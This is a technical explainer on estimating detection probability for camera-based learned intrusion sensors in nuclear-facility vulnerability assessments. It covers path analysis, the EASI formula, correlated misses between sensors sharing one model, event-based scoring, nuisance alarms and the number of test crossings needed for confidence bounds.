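# Estimating Detection Probability for Learned Intrusion Sensors in Vulnerability Assessments

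## What a detection probability is and how a vulnerability assessment uses it

A vulnerability assessment is a structured estimate of how well the security of a nuclear plant, or another target of theft or sabotage, would hold up against an attack. The assessor gives each part of the security system a number, such as how many seconds a locked door delays an intruder, and combines the numbers into a probability that guards arrive in time and defeat the attackers. For a sensor, the number is a detection probability, which is roughly the chance that the site notices an intruder crossing the ground the sensor covers. Engineers have had decades to learn how to estimate this probability for microwave beams and fence sensors. Assessors also need one for a camera that raises alarms through a trained computer model, and they use it in the same calculations, most of which date from the 1970s.

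### Detection, delay and response

*Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025), international guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes three functions of a protection system. Detection begins when a sensor or a person picks up a possible intrusion and ends when someone has established what caused the alarm. Delay comes from anything that slows the intruder, such as distance, fences, locks and walls. Response is the work of the guards, who must reach the intruder before the theft or sabotage is complete (interruption) and then stop the intruder or force a retreat (neutralization).

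*Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process* (Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues, 2025) notes that delay before detection contributes nothing to a system's effectiveness, because nobody responds until somebody knows about the intrusion. A thick wall outside the first sensor therefore adds nothing to the calculated effectiveness, while the same wall inside the first sensor may add a great deal. The report is a joint product of Sandia National Laboratories, the US government laboratory where much of this method originated, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants.

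Detection is more than an alarm. The sensing probability, P_S, is the probability that a sensor raises an alarm when an intruder crosses its zone. The detection probability, P_D, is the probability that the sensor raises the alarm, that the alarm reaches an assessor, and that the assessor correctly identifies its cause. Byrum and colleagues write it as a product:

P_D = P_S × P_T × P_A

P_T is the probability that the sensor's signal reaches the assessor, and P_A is the probability that the assessor judges it accurately. The IAEA leaves out P_T and uses P_S × P_A. If a sensor alarms on 95 of every 100 crossings and the operator correctly recognises 90 of every 100 real alarms, P_D is at most 0.855, which it reaches only when every signal gets through.

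US agencies define "detection" differently. For the Department of Energy (DOE), it means sensing plus assessment, as above. The NRC uses it for what DOE calls sensing and treats assessment separately, as Horowitz (2026) explains in *Topical Report for DMA*, a set of slides on licensing a new sensor system. The 90 percent figure in NRC guidance on perimeter alarms is a value for P_S, and an analyst who uses it as P_D in a DOE-style calculation assumes that the operator never misjudges an alarm. The symbols are safer to use than the word "detection" because usage varies even within the NRC's own work. Byrum and colleagues, several of them NRC staff, define P_D in the DOE way.

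### What the assessor collects

Byrum and colleagues divide an assessment into three phases. The assessor defines what the system must protect and against whom, then characterizes the site's detection, delay and response, then evaluates whether they suffice. If they do not, the site changes the system or its objectives and the assessor repeats the process. The IAEA's 2025 framework covers the same work in four steps: planning, collecting information, conducting the evaluation, and comparing the result with the requirements.

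A vulnerability assessment takes its adversary from the design basis threat, the official description of the adversary that a facility must be able to defeat. It specifies details such as the adversary's numbers, equipment and tactics, so that the assessor does not choose an adversary to get a preferred result. Byrum and colleagues advise NRC-licensed sites that use these assessments to review them at least every three years and include new test data each time.

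The numbers for individual sensors and barriers come from a data library, a collection of past performance results. Under the IAEA guidance, values can come from testing, modelling and simulation, or expert judgement, with judgement used when there are no data. Byrum and colleagues want the source of each value recorded. In their notional example, a badge check has a sensing value of 0.40 from two months of testing, a microwave sensor has 0.70 from a handbook for hypothetical facilities, and a closed-circuit camera has an assessment value of 0.95 from expert judgement. They also want the values to reflect actual performance rather than a required minimum, which is difficult because a sensor that passed a test for 90 percent may perform at 92 or 99 percent.

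A P_D is always specific to a type of intruder. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies for Regulated Facilities* (2019), the final report of an international research project, gives hypothetical sample data in which an outdoor video motion sensor has a P_D of 0.8 for a person without equipment, 0.6 for a person with hand tools and 0.9 for a vehicle. "The detection probability of this camera" therefore refers to several values, one for each type of intruder.

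### Building paths and finding the critical detection point

A path is a time-ordered series of tasks an adversary must complete to reach a target, with the location of each. Path analysis compares the time the adversary needs for the remaining tasks with the time from the alarm until the guards are in position, including assessment and communication.

The 2019 IAEA report works through a hypothetical path of eight tasks that take 180 seconds in total. The guards need 30 seconds to receive and assess the alarm and 60 seconds to receive the order and deploy, so their response takes 90 seconds. A sensor might detect the adversary at four places on the path, with P_D values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. After the third place, 108 seconds of tasks remain, which is enough for the response, but by the last place too little time remains. The critical detection point is the last point on a path at which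 detection still leaves the response force enough time, which here is the third place. Detection after it may help to recover stolen material or limit the damage, but it does not count towards interruption.

The probability of interruption, P_I, is then the probability of at least one detection at or before the critical detection point. The IAEA report gets it by working out the chance that every timely sensor misses and subtracting that from one:

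P_I = 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.968

The sensor with a P_D of 0.5 does not appear in the calculation of P_I, so replacing it with a perfect one would not change the result, but ten more seconds of delay in the right place could make a considerable difference.

A real site has many paths, so the analyst draws an adversary sequence diagram, which shows the protected areas as layers and the doors, gates, fences and walls as the ways through each layer. The IAEA's sample diagram has layers with 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3 ways through, which gives 144 paths. The analyst, or more often software, computes P_I for each path and reports the lowest, assuming that a prepared adversary will find that path. In the IAEA's illustration, two paths have a high P_I and a third has a P_I of 0.4, so the P_I reported for the target is 0.4.

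The method is also pessimistic within a path. For each task, the analyst normally enters the lowest P_D and the shortest delay among all the ways the adversary might carry it out, even when the stealthiest way is not the fastest. P_I is therefore conservative, provided that the analyst knows what those ways are.

Interruption is not victory. The probability of neutralization, P_N, is the probability that the guards defeat the adversary once they have interrupted the attack, and the overall effectiveness of the system is

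P_E = P_I × P_N

With a P_I of 0.99 and a P_N of 0.80, for example, P_E is about 0.79. Analysts estimate P_N by exercises, tabletop games or combat simulation. Guards who have had an extra minute of warning will often fight better, so P_N depends partly on the sensors, which the simple product ignores. *Summary of Analysis Methodology Results of the Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies (NUSAM)* (Snell, Rivers and Shull, 2017), from the same research project, gives a more exact version. For each sensing opportunity, it multiplies the probability that the adversary is first detected there by the P_I and P_N that follow from detection there, then adds up the results, so early detections count for more than late ones.

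Byrum and colleagues go further for commercial plants. They recommend putting the detection probabilities directly into a combat simulation and running each scenario several hundred times. An adversary who gets past one layer continues to the next, and the simulation yields P_E directly. They keep path analysis for finding the routes worth simulating, especially at sites still under design. The simulation still needs each sensor's P_D as an input, and the question of how the sensors relate to each other remains. If the simulation draws a new random number at each sensor, it treats misses as independent, just as the hand calculation does.

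### The EASI formula

The standard hand calculation is the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, or EASI, which Harold Bennett developed at Sandia in the 1970s. Bennett (1977) presented it in *EASI* as simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator, and warned that its usefulness depends on whether the user can obtain data that reflect the conditions the adversary's actions create. Sasser (1977) gave the full formula and the calculator programs in *EASI on the HP-25, HP-65, and HP-67*.

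EASI improves on the bare critical detection point by admitting that nobody knows the times exactly. For a path with three sensors it reads:

P_I = P(A1) × P(R|A1)
 + [1 − P(A1)] × P(A2) × P(R|A2)
 + [1 − P(A1)] × [1 − P(A2)] × P(A3) × P(R|A3)

P(A1) is the probability that sensor 1 leads to an alarm that reaches the guards. It is the detection probability at that sensor multiplied by P(C), the probability that the message gets through to the guards. P(R|A1) is the probability that the guards arrive before the adversary finishes, given that the alarm came from sensor 1. The factors in square brackets are the probabilities that the earlier sensors produced no alarm. Each line is the probability that the first alarm comes from a given sensor and comes early enough. Longer paths add more lines.

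To find P(R|A), the analyst adds up the average times of the adversary's remaining tasks and subtracts the average response time to get the margin. The variance of the margin is the sum of the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) of the remaining tasks and of the response. Sasser assumes that the times are independent and normally distributed, so P(R|A) is the probability that the margin is above zero. Calculators in 1977 could not easily evaluate the integral for this probability, so EASI uses a close approximation, e^x / (1 + e^x), where x is 1.7 times the average margin divided by its standard deviation. Sasser also places every sensor at the beginning of a task. The IAEA's 2019 example puts detection at the end of the task, and on a tight timeline that difference alone can move the critical detection point.

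Sasser's test problem shows what the formula does to a good sensor in a poor place. The guards take 4 minutes on average, and P(C) is 0.9. Sensor 1, a camera outside the building, has a detection probability of only 0.3, but 7.19 minutes of tasks follow it, so an alarm there is almost certainly in time. Sensor 2, on the building's outer door, has 0.97, with 4.19 minutes left. The margin is 0.19 minutes, about 11 seconds, and given the spread in the times the guards win that race roughly 69 times in 100. Sensor 3 also has 0.97 and stands at the target itself, where 6 seconds remain. It contributes practically nothing. The total is

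0.27 × 1.00 + 0.73 × 0.873 × 0.69 + 0 ≈ 0.71

which agrees with Sasser's printed answer of 0.712. An analyst who used fixed average times would have counted sensors 1 and 2 as fully timely and arrived at about 0.91.

Delay and response time can matter as much as the sensors. In a solved exercise from a Sandia training course, *Path Analysis* (2011), a path with a response time of 146 seconds has a P_I of 0.54. Cutting the response time to 90 seconds raises P_I to 0.88, and then adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 0.99. Adding another fence sensor after that leaves P_I unchanged to two decimal places.

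EASI handles one path at a time. So did the personal-computer version, Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, and its users had to make sure they had found the most critical scenarios. Sandia and others later wrote software that searches all the paths. ASSESS, a DOE-funded program that came out in 1989, picked the ten paths with the lowest P_I, and its successor ATLAS also computes the most vulnerable paths.

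Independence enters the formula in the square brackets. Sasser states the assumption for the times but leaves it implicit for the detections, by multiplying their probabilities. The formula would hold without assuming independent detections if P(A2) meant the probability that sensor 2 alarms given that sensor 1 has missed the same intruder. But testers measure sensor 2 by itself, on intruders of all kinds, and the analyst enters that result. Trainees on the Sandia course learn the rule of multiplying the probabilities of nondetection and subtracting the product from one. The exercise applies the rule to a door with a magnetic switch that misses half the time and a microwave sensor that misses one time in ten, which gives a detection probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95.

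The rule is quite plausible for those two devices, because a switch that responds to the movement of a door and a beam that responds to a body in a room are unlikely to fail together. The IAEA's sample data suggest that this is not true of all sensors, since they give several outdoor sensors a combined P_D of 0.99 against a person without equipment if the sensors are complementary and only 0.9 if they are not. An analyst who uses such a table allows for shared weaknesses within one layer of protection, but the standard formula does not allow for them between layers.

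### A notional site with three cameras

Consider a site invented for illustration, with one path to its target and three cameras along the path. Camera 1 and camera 2 stand before the critical detection point, and camera 3 stands after it. Each has a P_D of 0.90. Transmission and assessment are certain, so P_D equals P_S, and messages to the guards always get through. The times are fixed, so P(R|A) is 1 for cameras 1 and 2 and 0 for camera 3. EASI then shrinks to

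P_I = 1 − (1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.90) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99

Out of 100 intruders, camera 1 detects 90 and camera 2 detects 9 of the remaining 10, so 99 are detected early enough for guards to interrupt them. Camera 3 would detect the last intruder nine times in ten, but too late for guards to respond, so it does not add to P_I, the probability of interruption.

The result looks very reassuring for equipment that misses one intruder in ten, and it might well be justified for different kinds of sensors, such as microwave and fence sensors. But suppose all three cameras send their video to copies of the same trained model.

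### What makes a sensor learned

A learned sensor is an intrusion sensor whose alarm decision depends at least partly on a model trained from data. The usual example is a person detector running on camera video. Developers train the model on many images with the people marked, adjusting its internal parameters until its output matches the markings. In use, the model gives each possible person in the picture a score, and the system raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more intruders but also produces more nuisance alarms, which have harmless causes such as animals and weather.

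An engineer can write down how a microwave sensor works. A transmitter and a receiver maintain a field, a body moving through the field disturbs it, and the sensor alarms when the disturbance is large enough. A fence sensor works similarly, using vibration or strain. Such sensors have a physical detection limit, which Byrum and colleagues use as an example of a quantity that is fixed for a given set of conditions even though nobody can state it exactly. Testers do know that a small disturbance is harder to sense than a large one, so they can look for the smallest signal that the design basis threat would produce, test there, and have some reason to expect that the sensor will do at least as well in easier cases.

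A trained model's misses come from its training data and need not follow any such scale. A person who is large, close and well lit may score low because few of the training images resembled that posture, clothing or background, and nothing in the physics of the camera would lead a tester to expect it. The difference from older sensors is one of degree. Cameras also have physical limits, such as darkness, fog and too few pixels on the target, and a badly installed microwave sensor has blind spots that no textbook predicts. But physics explains most failures of the older sensors, while for a learned sensor it explains only those the tester could have guessed.

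Nuclear security already has a system close to this boundary. Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA) is a Sandia algorithm that distinguishes intruders from natural sources of alarms by the intruders' deliberate movement. Horowitz writes that DMA fuses complementary sensors, such as radar, passive radio frequency, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), sonar and video, and that Sandia has repeatedly tested whether it lowers nuisance alarm rates and detects intruders beyond the fence and in water. Horowitz concludes that a commercial plant could use DMA for both detection and assessment, given performance testing and a number of exemptions from or alternatives to NRC requirements.

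Horowitz names DMA's inputs and its principle but does not identify any part of it as trained from data, so that description does not establish that DMA is a learned sensor. Either fixed rules or trained models can fuse signals and judge motion. The definition covers a DMA installation only if a trained person detector supplies the video input or developers fitted the motion test to recorded tracks, because its alarms then depend partly on a learned component. An assessor has to find out from the developer whether either is true of the version on the site. Fusion does give some protection against a video model's blind spots, because there is no reason to expect a radar to share them, but how much depends on whether the system can still raise an alarm when the video model has detected nothing.

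### Stability and independence

The figure of 0.99 for the notional site depends on two assumptions. The first is that the 0.90 that testers measured still holds on the night of the attack. An analyst makes this assumption whenever they take a value from the data library. Path analysis allows for an adversary who picks the worst route and the worst known method, but it takes the list of methods as given, and with a learned sensor nobody can be confident that the list is complete. The scene or the software may also change. If the true figure for cameras 1 and 2 were 0.80, P_I would fall to 0.96, and the number of intruders who get past both cameras would rise from one in 100 to four in 100.

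The other is independence, which means that camera 2 must be as likely to detect the intruders camera 1 missed as it is to detect anyone else. Snell and colleagues worked out lower bounds on the combined probability that hold without independence. If the second sensor does at least as well on the first one's misses as it does in general, the usual formula gives a lower bound. If it does worse, the only guaranteed lower bound is the detection probability of the better sensor alone. For the notional site, that means a P_I between 0.90 and 0.99. Two cameras that run the same model and see the same person in the same clothes and weather are much more likely to fall into the second case, and at 0.90 camera 2 adds nothing.

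## Defining a detection, a miss and a trial for a learned sensor

To measure how often two cameras miss the same intruder, a tester first needs a rule for what counts as a miss by one of them. The tester calculates the sensing probability, P_S, by dividing the number of crossings that raised an alarm by the total number of crossings, where a crossing is one complete attempt by a test intruder to pass through the sensor's zone. Both counts can be ambiguous. An alarm may come eight seconds after the intruder has left the picture, or because a fox ran past at the same moment. The test intruder may turn back halfway. Two testers who treat such cases differently will get different values of P_S from the same sensor.

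The developer of a learned sensor usually already has a test score from still images, which is not a detection probability, although it looks like one.

### What the tester fixes in writing

Seven things need to be on paper before the first crossing, because a tester who settles them afterwards will be tempted by whichever definition gives the better number. These are invented entries for camera 1 of the notional site:

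| Item | Entry for camera 1 |
|---|---|
| Target | One person of at least 35 kg, walking, running, crawling, jumping or rolling |
| Zone | The strip 6.1 metres deep inside the fence, between two marked posts |
| Deadline | Alarm reaches the alarm station before the person leaves the strip |
| Model version | Exact identity of the model file and of the tracking software |
| Alarm threshold | Score of 0.50 or more in at least 3 of 10 successive frames |
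| Camera settings | Position, lens, resolution, frame rate, compression, day or night mode |
| Permitted conditions | Day, or night with site lighting on; any rain; visibility above 100 metres |

The definition of the target follows the NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997), or Regulatory Guide 5.44, which describes ways of meeting the US rules on perimeter alarms that the agency's staff will accept. Its design goal is to detect a person weighing at least 35 kg who runs, walks, crawls, jumps or rolls through the perimeter. Weight is a rough stand-in for size, which strongly affects a microwave sensor's response. A camera cannot measure weight, so the tester of a learned sensor should also specify properties that the model may respond to, such as the person's height in pixels, posture, clothing and contrast with the ground.

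The deadline for an alarm is hard to set because intruders move at very different speeds. The NRC puts running at about 5 metres a second and crawling at about 3 centimetres a second, so a runner crosses a 6.1-metre strip in 1.2 seconds, while a crawler takes more than three minutes. If the deadline were ten seconds from entry, an alarm could count as timely after the runner had left the strip, and as late when the crawler still had 5.8 metres to go. The deadline should come from the path analysis. If the analyst has placed the detection at the start of the crawl and the alarm comes only at the end, the guards have three minutes less than the calculation assumes. The analyst and the tester therefore have to agree on one position for the alarm.

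They also have to distinguish P_S from P_D. A test that records only alarms measures P_S, so the operator's contribution to P_D has to be tested separately.

The NRC wants sites to record the settings of adjustable parameters and to justify later changes. A learned sensor has many such parameters, and some are controlled by people who don't work on the model. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems*, a technical report for the NRC (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), notes that in older video motion detection, compressing the picture by more than 20 percent begins to blur fine detail, first at the far end of the camera's view. A network engineer who raises the compression to save bandwidth may therefore change P_S without knowing it. In the record, a new model version counts as a different sensor until someone shows otherwise.

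The permitted test conditions determine which crossings count as trials. If low sun blinds the camera and the sensor misses a crossing, the tester cannot declare that crossing invalid afterwards unless the written conditions excluded low sun. If they did exclude it, the P_S does not cover the hour after sunrise, and the site needs another means of detection for that hour.

Regulatory Guide 5.44 gives little help beyond this. It has criteria for seven kinds of sensor, from microwave beams to fence vibration, and treats cameras as a means of assessing alarms. Any other kind of sensor needs performance tests by the licensee and by a qualified independent body, such as a national laboratory, before the NRC will consider it. In their *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* of June 2020, NRC staff concluded that the guide was "technically out of date" and did not account for technologies that need different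 testing. A draft revision, the NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), keeps the 35 kg target but is not final. The 1997 version is still the latest in force, according to the NRC's *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)* list, last updated in September 2026. The rules behind the guide may change too, since the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes to revise the agency's security regulations.

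### Why image scores are not detection probabilities

Developers of person detectors mostly report precision, recall and mean average precision. All three start from still images on which annotators have drawn a box around every person. The model draws its own boxes, and each counts as correct if it overlaps an annotator's box closely enough. Recall is the share of the marked people that the model found. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that were correct. Both change with the alarm threshold, so developers also compute average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall as the threshold falls. Mean average precision is the mean of the average precisions for every kind of object the model detects, which may include cars and dogs.

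Mean average precision is of little use to an assessor. It summarises performance across many thresholds, while the site runs at one, and it depends partly on how accurately the model places boxes, which an alarm does not need. Recall for people at the site's own threshold is more useful, but it counts each appearance of a person in an image rather than each intruder. Suppose one runner and one crawler cross the 6.1-metre strip in view of a camera that records 25 frames a second. The runner appears in about 30 frames and the crawler in about 5,080. If the model detects the crawler in 95 percent of its frames and never detects the runner, recall over all the frames is 94 percent, even though the model has missed one of the two intruders.

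### How the same recall gives different results

Few systems raise an alarm based on a single frame. Tracking software links boxes in successive frames that seem to belong to the same person, and a timing rule triggers the alarm once enough of the linked boxes have high scores. Suppose the system examines ten frames of each crossing, an alarm requires scores above the threshold in at least three of them, and recall per frame is 0.6.

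If the frames were independent, like ten tosses of a weighted coin, the chance of two or fewer successes would be

0.4^10 + 10 × 0.6 × 0.4^9 + 45 × 0.6^2 × 0.4^8 ≈ 0.012

and P_S would be about 0.99. But the next frame shows the same person in the same coat against the same wall a fraction of a second later. If whatever troubles the model lasts for the whole crossing, the model finds the person in all ten frames or in none, and P_S is only 0.60. Other patterns give other values, although recall per frame is 0.6 in each of them:

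| How the model's successes fall | P_S |
|---|---|
| Every intruder found in exactly six frames | 1.00 |
| Every frame independent | 0.99 |
| Half of intruders easy (0.9 per frame), half hard (0.3 per frame) | 0.81 |
| All ten frames or none | 0.60 |
| Half of intruders found in all ten frames, half in only two | 0.50 |

Under this rule P_S can be anything from 0.50 to 1.00, and the recall figure does not narrow the range. A faster camera does not necessarily help either, because in the "all or none" case a hundred frames are no better than ten. Only a count of detected and missed crossings shows which row describes the sensor.

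*Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning*, a 2018 paper by Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues at Sandia, gives some evidence on how much extra frames add. Its scheme is meant to reduce the nuisance alarms that reach operators. When a conventional sensor raises an alarm, an algorithm examines the video leading up to it. If the algorithm is confident that the cause was harmless, the system logs the alarm without showing it to the operator. If the algorithm is less sure, the operator gets a warning with its best guess.

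The footage came from i-LIDS, a British government library of test video. It showed a fence line by day and night, with animals, rain and people who walked, ran or rolled. Two existing image networks turned each frame into a list of numbers, without retraining on security video. Two sequence algorithms then labelled each stretch of video "person" or "background". One was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which learns what to keep from earlier frames. The other was a liquid state machine, which feeds the frames into a fixed random network and trains only the final layer.

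Each stretch spanned 50 frames, or two seconds, and the number of frames the algorithms received varied. The LSTM labelled 88.0 percent of stretches correctly with one frame, 93.1 percent with ten, and 92.9 percent with all fifty. Going from one frame to ten removed about two fifths of the errors, and going from ten to fifty removed none. The researchers explain that neighbouring frames differ too little for the algorithm to learn from, which is another effect of the dependence between frames. The networks are long out of date, but newer ones seem likely to show the same flattening, since it comes mostly from the video.

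The 93.1 percent figure pools both kinds of error over two-second stretches of video, so it is not a P_S. Galiardi and colleagues did not measure alarms per day. They also do not state whether stretches from one video could fall into both the training and the test data, an overlap that would inflate the figure. An earlier Sandia system that classified single frames did better, apparently because its developers had adapted the image network to security footage.

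Any such filter can also hide a real intruder. If a microwave sensor senses 95 percent of intruders and the filter wrongly hides 5 percent of the real alarms, the operator sees alarms for about 90 percent of intruders. The paper's closing sentence swaps the two errors, using "false negative" to mean a nuisance alarm. This small slip would reverse the meaning of the result in a test plan.

### Scoring whole events

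Scoring by crossing is an old idea in video security. *The i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) describes how the Home Office, the British interior ministry, tested commercial systems on recorded video. In the "sterile zone" test, an event is the presence of a person between two security fences. One or more alarms within ten seconds of the start of the event count as a single detection, and no alarm in that time counts as a miss. Any later alarm counts as false. If a system first raises an alarm 30 seconds after a crawling intruder enters the zone, the test therefore records both a miss and a false alarm.

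Recall in this test is the share of events detected, so it is a genuine P_S for the recorded footage. The trouble is the final mark, which combines recall with precision, here the share of alarms that were genuine:

F1 = (1 + α) × recall × precision / (recall + α × precision)

The weight α is 0.65 for a system that alerts a guard in real time and 75 for one that only triggers a recorder, where false alarms matter less. With α at 0.65, a system with a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.80 scores 0.85, and so does one with a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.89, although the second misses four times as many intruders. The Home Office also kept the pass marks secret, so a buyer who knows only that a product passed cannot work out its P_S.

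Precision also depends on how often intrusions occur. A sensor with a P_S of 0.95 and one nuisance alarm a day has a precision of 0.99 on a day with 100 staged intrusions. At a site where one intruder comes every ten years, the same sensor's precision is practically zero. The number of nuisance alarms per zone per day does not depend on how often intrusions occur.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which annotated some of the i-LIDS video frame by frame, has run its own evaluations, called Activities in Extended Video (ActEV). These also score events, but they treat misses and false alarms separately, measuring the share of activities a system misses at a given level of false alarms. A vulnerability assessment needs results in this form. However, most of the activities are ordinary, such as a person getting into a car, so an ActEV result does not supply a P_S for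 intruders.

i-LIDS is no longer a live programme in its original form. The Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*, a guidance page that the government has since withdrawn, gives 30 November 2014 as the end of distribution, with the testing company BRE still offering commercial sterile-zone evaluations at that time. Parts of i-LIDS survive in the IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2024), the final draft of an international standard for testing and grading video analytics. It has clauses on sterile zones and intrusion detection, and its annexes reuse i-LIDS scenario definitions.

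### The threshold and the nuisance alarms

P_S cannot be interpreted without the nuisance alarm rate at the same setting, because a sensor that alarms all the time has a P_S of 1. A camera that alarms at random 100 times a day and cannot recognise people has about a one in five chance of alarming during a crawl of three minutes and 23 seconds. A tester who counts any alarm as a detection will therefore measure a P_S of about 0.2 for crawlers. At one alarm a day, the chance falls to about one in 400.

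Regulatory Guide 5.44 sets a design goal of no more than one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day. The NRC defines a false alarm as one without an apparent cause and a nuisance alarm as one with an identified, harmless cause. The two are hard to tell apart with a learned sensor. When the model mistakes a pole's shadow for a person, the alarm has an identifiable cause, but the model is arguably at fault. It is simpler to count every alarm that no intruder caused and compare the total with two per zone per day.

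The effect of the threshold on P_D, which also covers the operator's assessment, is less obvious. These figures are invented, and transmission is certain:

| Alarm threshold | P_S | Nuisance alarms per zone per day | P_A | P_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.97 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

At the lowest threshold, a site with 20 such zones has 280 nuisance alarms a day, or about one every five minutes, and the operator starts to dismiss real alarms, so the setting with the highest P_S does not have the highest P_D. How fast P_A falls at a real site has to be measured, and testing the sensor alone is not enough.

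Crossings and nuisance alarms need separate tests, because crossing tests need people to make the crossings and nuisance alarms have to be counted over a long period. The NRC advises sites to gather alarm data for the first year after installing a new system, since nuisance alarm rates depend heavily on location. Both tests have to use the same model version, threshold and camera settings. Otherwise a supplier can accurately quote a P_S from a sensitive setting and a nuisance alarm rate from a strict one, even though the sensor may not achieve both at the same setting.

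### Substitute targets

Most sites test whether microwave sensors detect crawlers by slowly pulling an aluminium sphere, 30 centimetres across, through the beam on a non-metallic sled. They use the sphere because adults who weigh 35 kg are hard to find and crawling across gravel 30 times is unpleasant. Bowen and colleagues explain that the sphere has the same cross-section at microwave frequencies as an intruder who lies parallel to the beam. Its cross-section is the same from every side, so the results are more repeatable than those of human crawlers, who differ in size and skill. Even a dent makes the sphere appear larger to the sensor. Bowen and colleagues suggest that a small person also do real crawls in a limited number of places.

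The sphere can stand in for an intruder because a microwave sensor responds to a known physical quantity, and the sphere matches the intruder in that quantity. No such quantity is known for a model that recognises people in images. A person detector is correct to ignore the sphere and wrong to alarm on it, but neither result shows whether it would detect a crawling person. The sphere is still useful in a system that fuses video with radar, but only for testing the radar.

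Bowen and colleagues recommend testing video motion detection with real people who walk, run and crawl under the lowest contrast the site expects. That seems right for learned sensors too. Some substitutes are still useful for narrower tests. In i-LIDS, the Home Office used the Rotakin, a standard test figure, to gauge how tall a person would appear at a given distance, and used live actors for the intrusions. The draft IEC standard has an annex on using an LED screen as a test target. A screen can confirm that the camera, network and alarm display work together, but the model's input is then a picture of a person, with the screen's own brightness and edges.

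A dummy in ordinary clothes is a more attractive substitute for a live person because it can stay out in the rain all night. Before relying on one, a site would have to test the dummy and live people on the same crossings and show that the model misses both about equally often. That comparison requires more live crossings at the start than it saves, and its result holds only for the model version tested.

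## How many test crossings a detection claim needs

If live intruders cross camera 1's zone 29 times at the notional site and the camera raises an alarm every time, its measured detection rate is 100 percent. But a camera that misses one intruder in twenty would have a 23 percent chance of the same result. The tester has to work out how poor the sensor could be and still have a fair chance of detecting every crossing, which depends on the number of crossings.

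### Tests without a miss

The calculation treats each crossing like a toss of a weighted coin. The sensor detects the intruder with the same probability p every time, and one crossing has no influence on the next. The number of detections then follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of n detections in n crossings is p^n. A tester who wants to claim a P_S of at least p with 95 percent confidence makes n large enough that a sensor at exactly p would get through without a miss no more than 5 percent of the time:

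p^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(p), which is negative and so turns the inequality round, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For p = 0.90 this is 2.996 / 0.105 = 28.4, so the tester needs 29 crossings. The table also gives the number of crossings needed when the tester allows one or two misses, which takes a longer calculation.

| P_S claimed at 95 percent confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
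|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The first column is approximately three divided by the miss rate, so each extra nine in the detection probability requires about ten times as many crossings. At the NRC's crawling speed, 29 crawls across the 6.1-metre strip take about an hour and 40 minutes, 299 take 17 hours, and 2,995 take a week of continuous crawling.

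Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009), in *Pass-Fail Testing*, derive the same formula for NIST and point out that the number of tests rises far faster as the claimed probability approaches 1 than as the confidence level approaches 1. At a P_S of 0.90, raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent takes 15 more crossings. At 95 percent confidence, raising P_S from 0.90 to 0.99 takes 270 more.

The formula holds only if p stays constant throughout the test and the crossings are independent. Both conditions are hard to meet with a learned sensor. For example, 29 crossings by one person in one coat may amount to far fewer than 29 independent trials.

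### Results with misses

The usual method for turning any test result into a confidence bound is named after Clopper and Pearson. Say the camera detected 45 of 46 crossings. Imagine a sensor with a P_S of 0.99, which would do at least that well in 92 percent of tests. Then lower the imagined P_S until a result of 45 or better has only a 5 percent chance. At 0.90 the chance is 4.8 percent, so the bound is just above 0.90. In symbols, for k misses in n crossings, the bound L is the solution of

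Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × (1 − L)^i × L^(n − i) = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n crossings are misses. With no misses the sum shrinks to L^n = 0.05, the rule above. Few assessors solve the equation by hand, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Tables for Trials and Failures with PD for Designated Confidence Level* (2014) list the answers by number of trials and by number of failures.

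The same test result can support different detection probabilities at different confidence levels. In an example from Gilliam and colleagues, 29 detections in 30 trials support a detection probability above 0.90 with 81 percent confidence, or above 0.85 with 95 percent confidence. A detection probability quoted without its confidence level is therefore incomplete.

Ninety-five percent confidence means that if a tester uses the method repeatedly on different sensors, the bound will be higher than the true P_S in at most 5 percent of tests. People often misread it as a 95 percent chance that this particular sensor's P_S is above the bound. Calculating that chance requires an assumption about how good the sensor was likely to be before the test.

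Software can mislead the tester in two ways. Many programs print a two-sided interval, which puts 2.5 percent in each tail. For 30 detections in 30 crossings, the lower end of that interval is 0.884, but the assessor needs the one-sided bound, which is 0.905. The second problem is the textbook formula, which subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation from the measured share. After a perfect test that standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives a lower bound of 1.00. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, warns against the textbook formula even for fairly large samples, and recommends exact or Bayesian methods for fewer than about 20 to 40 trials.

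### The criterion in Regulatory Guide 5.44

The NRC's guide on perimeter alarms sets a design goal of 90 percent probability of detection with 95 percent confidence, or "90/95". In its model test, the sensor must detect all 30 crossings of a segment, although 29 detections in 29 crossings would also meet the goal. The site tests the most vulnerable part of each segment with every applicable crossing method, and repeats the hardest method more often if the crossings cannot be divided equally. It tests the segments in random order so that morning light or the weather does not always favour the same one. The guide also allows weekly testing, with the crossings accumulated over a year.

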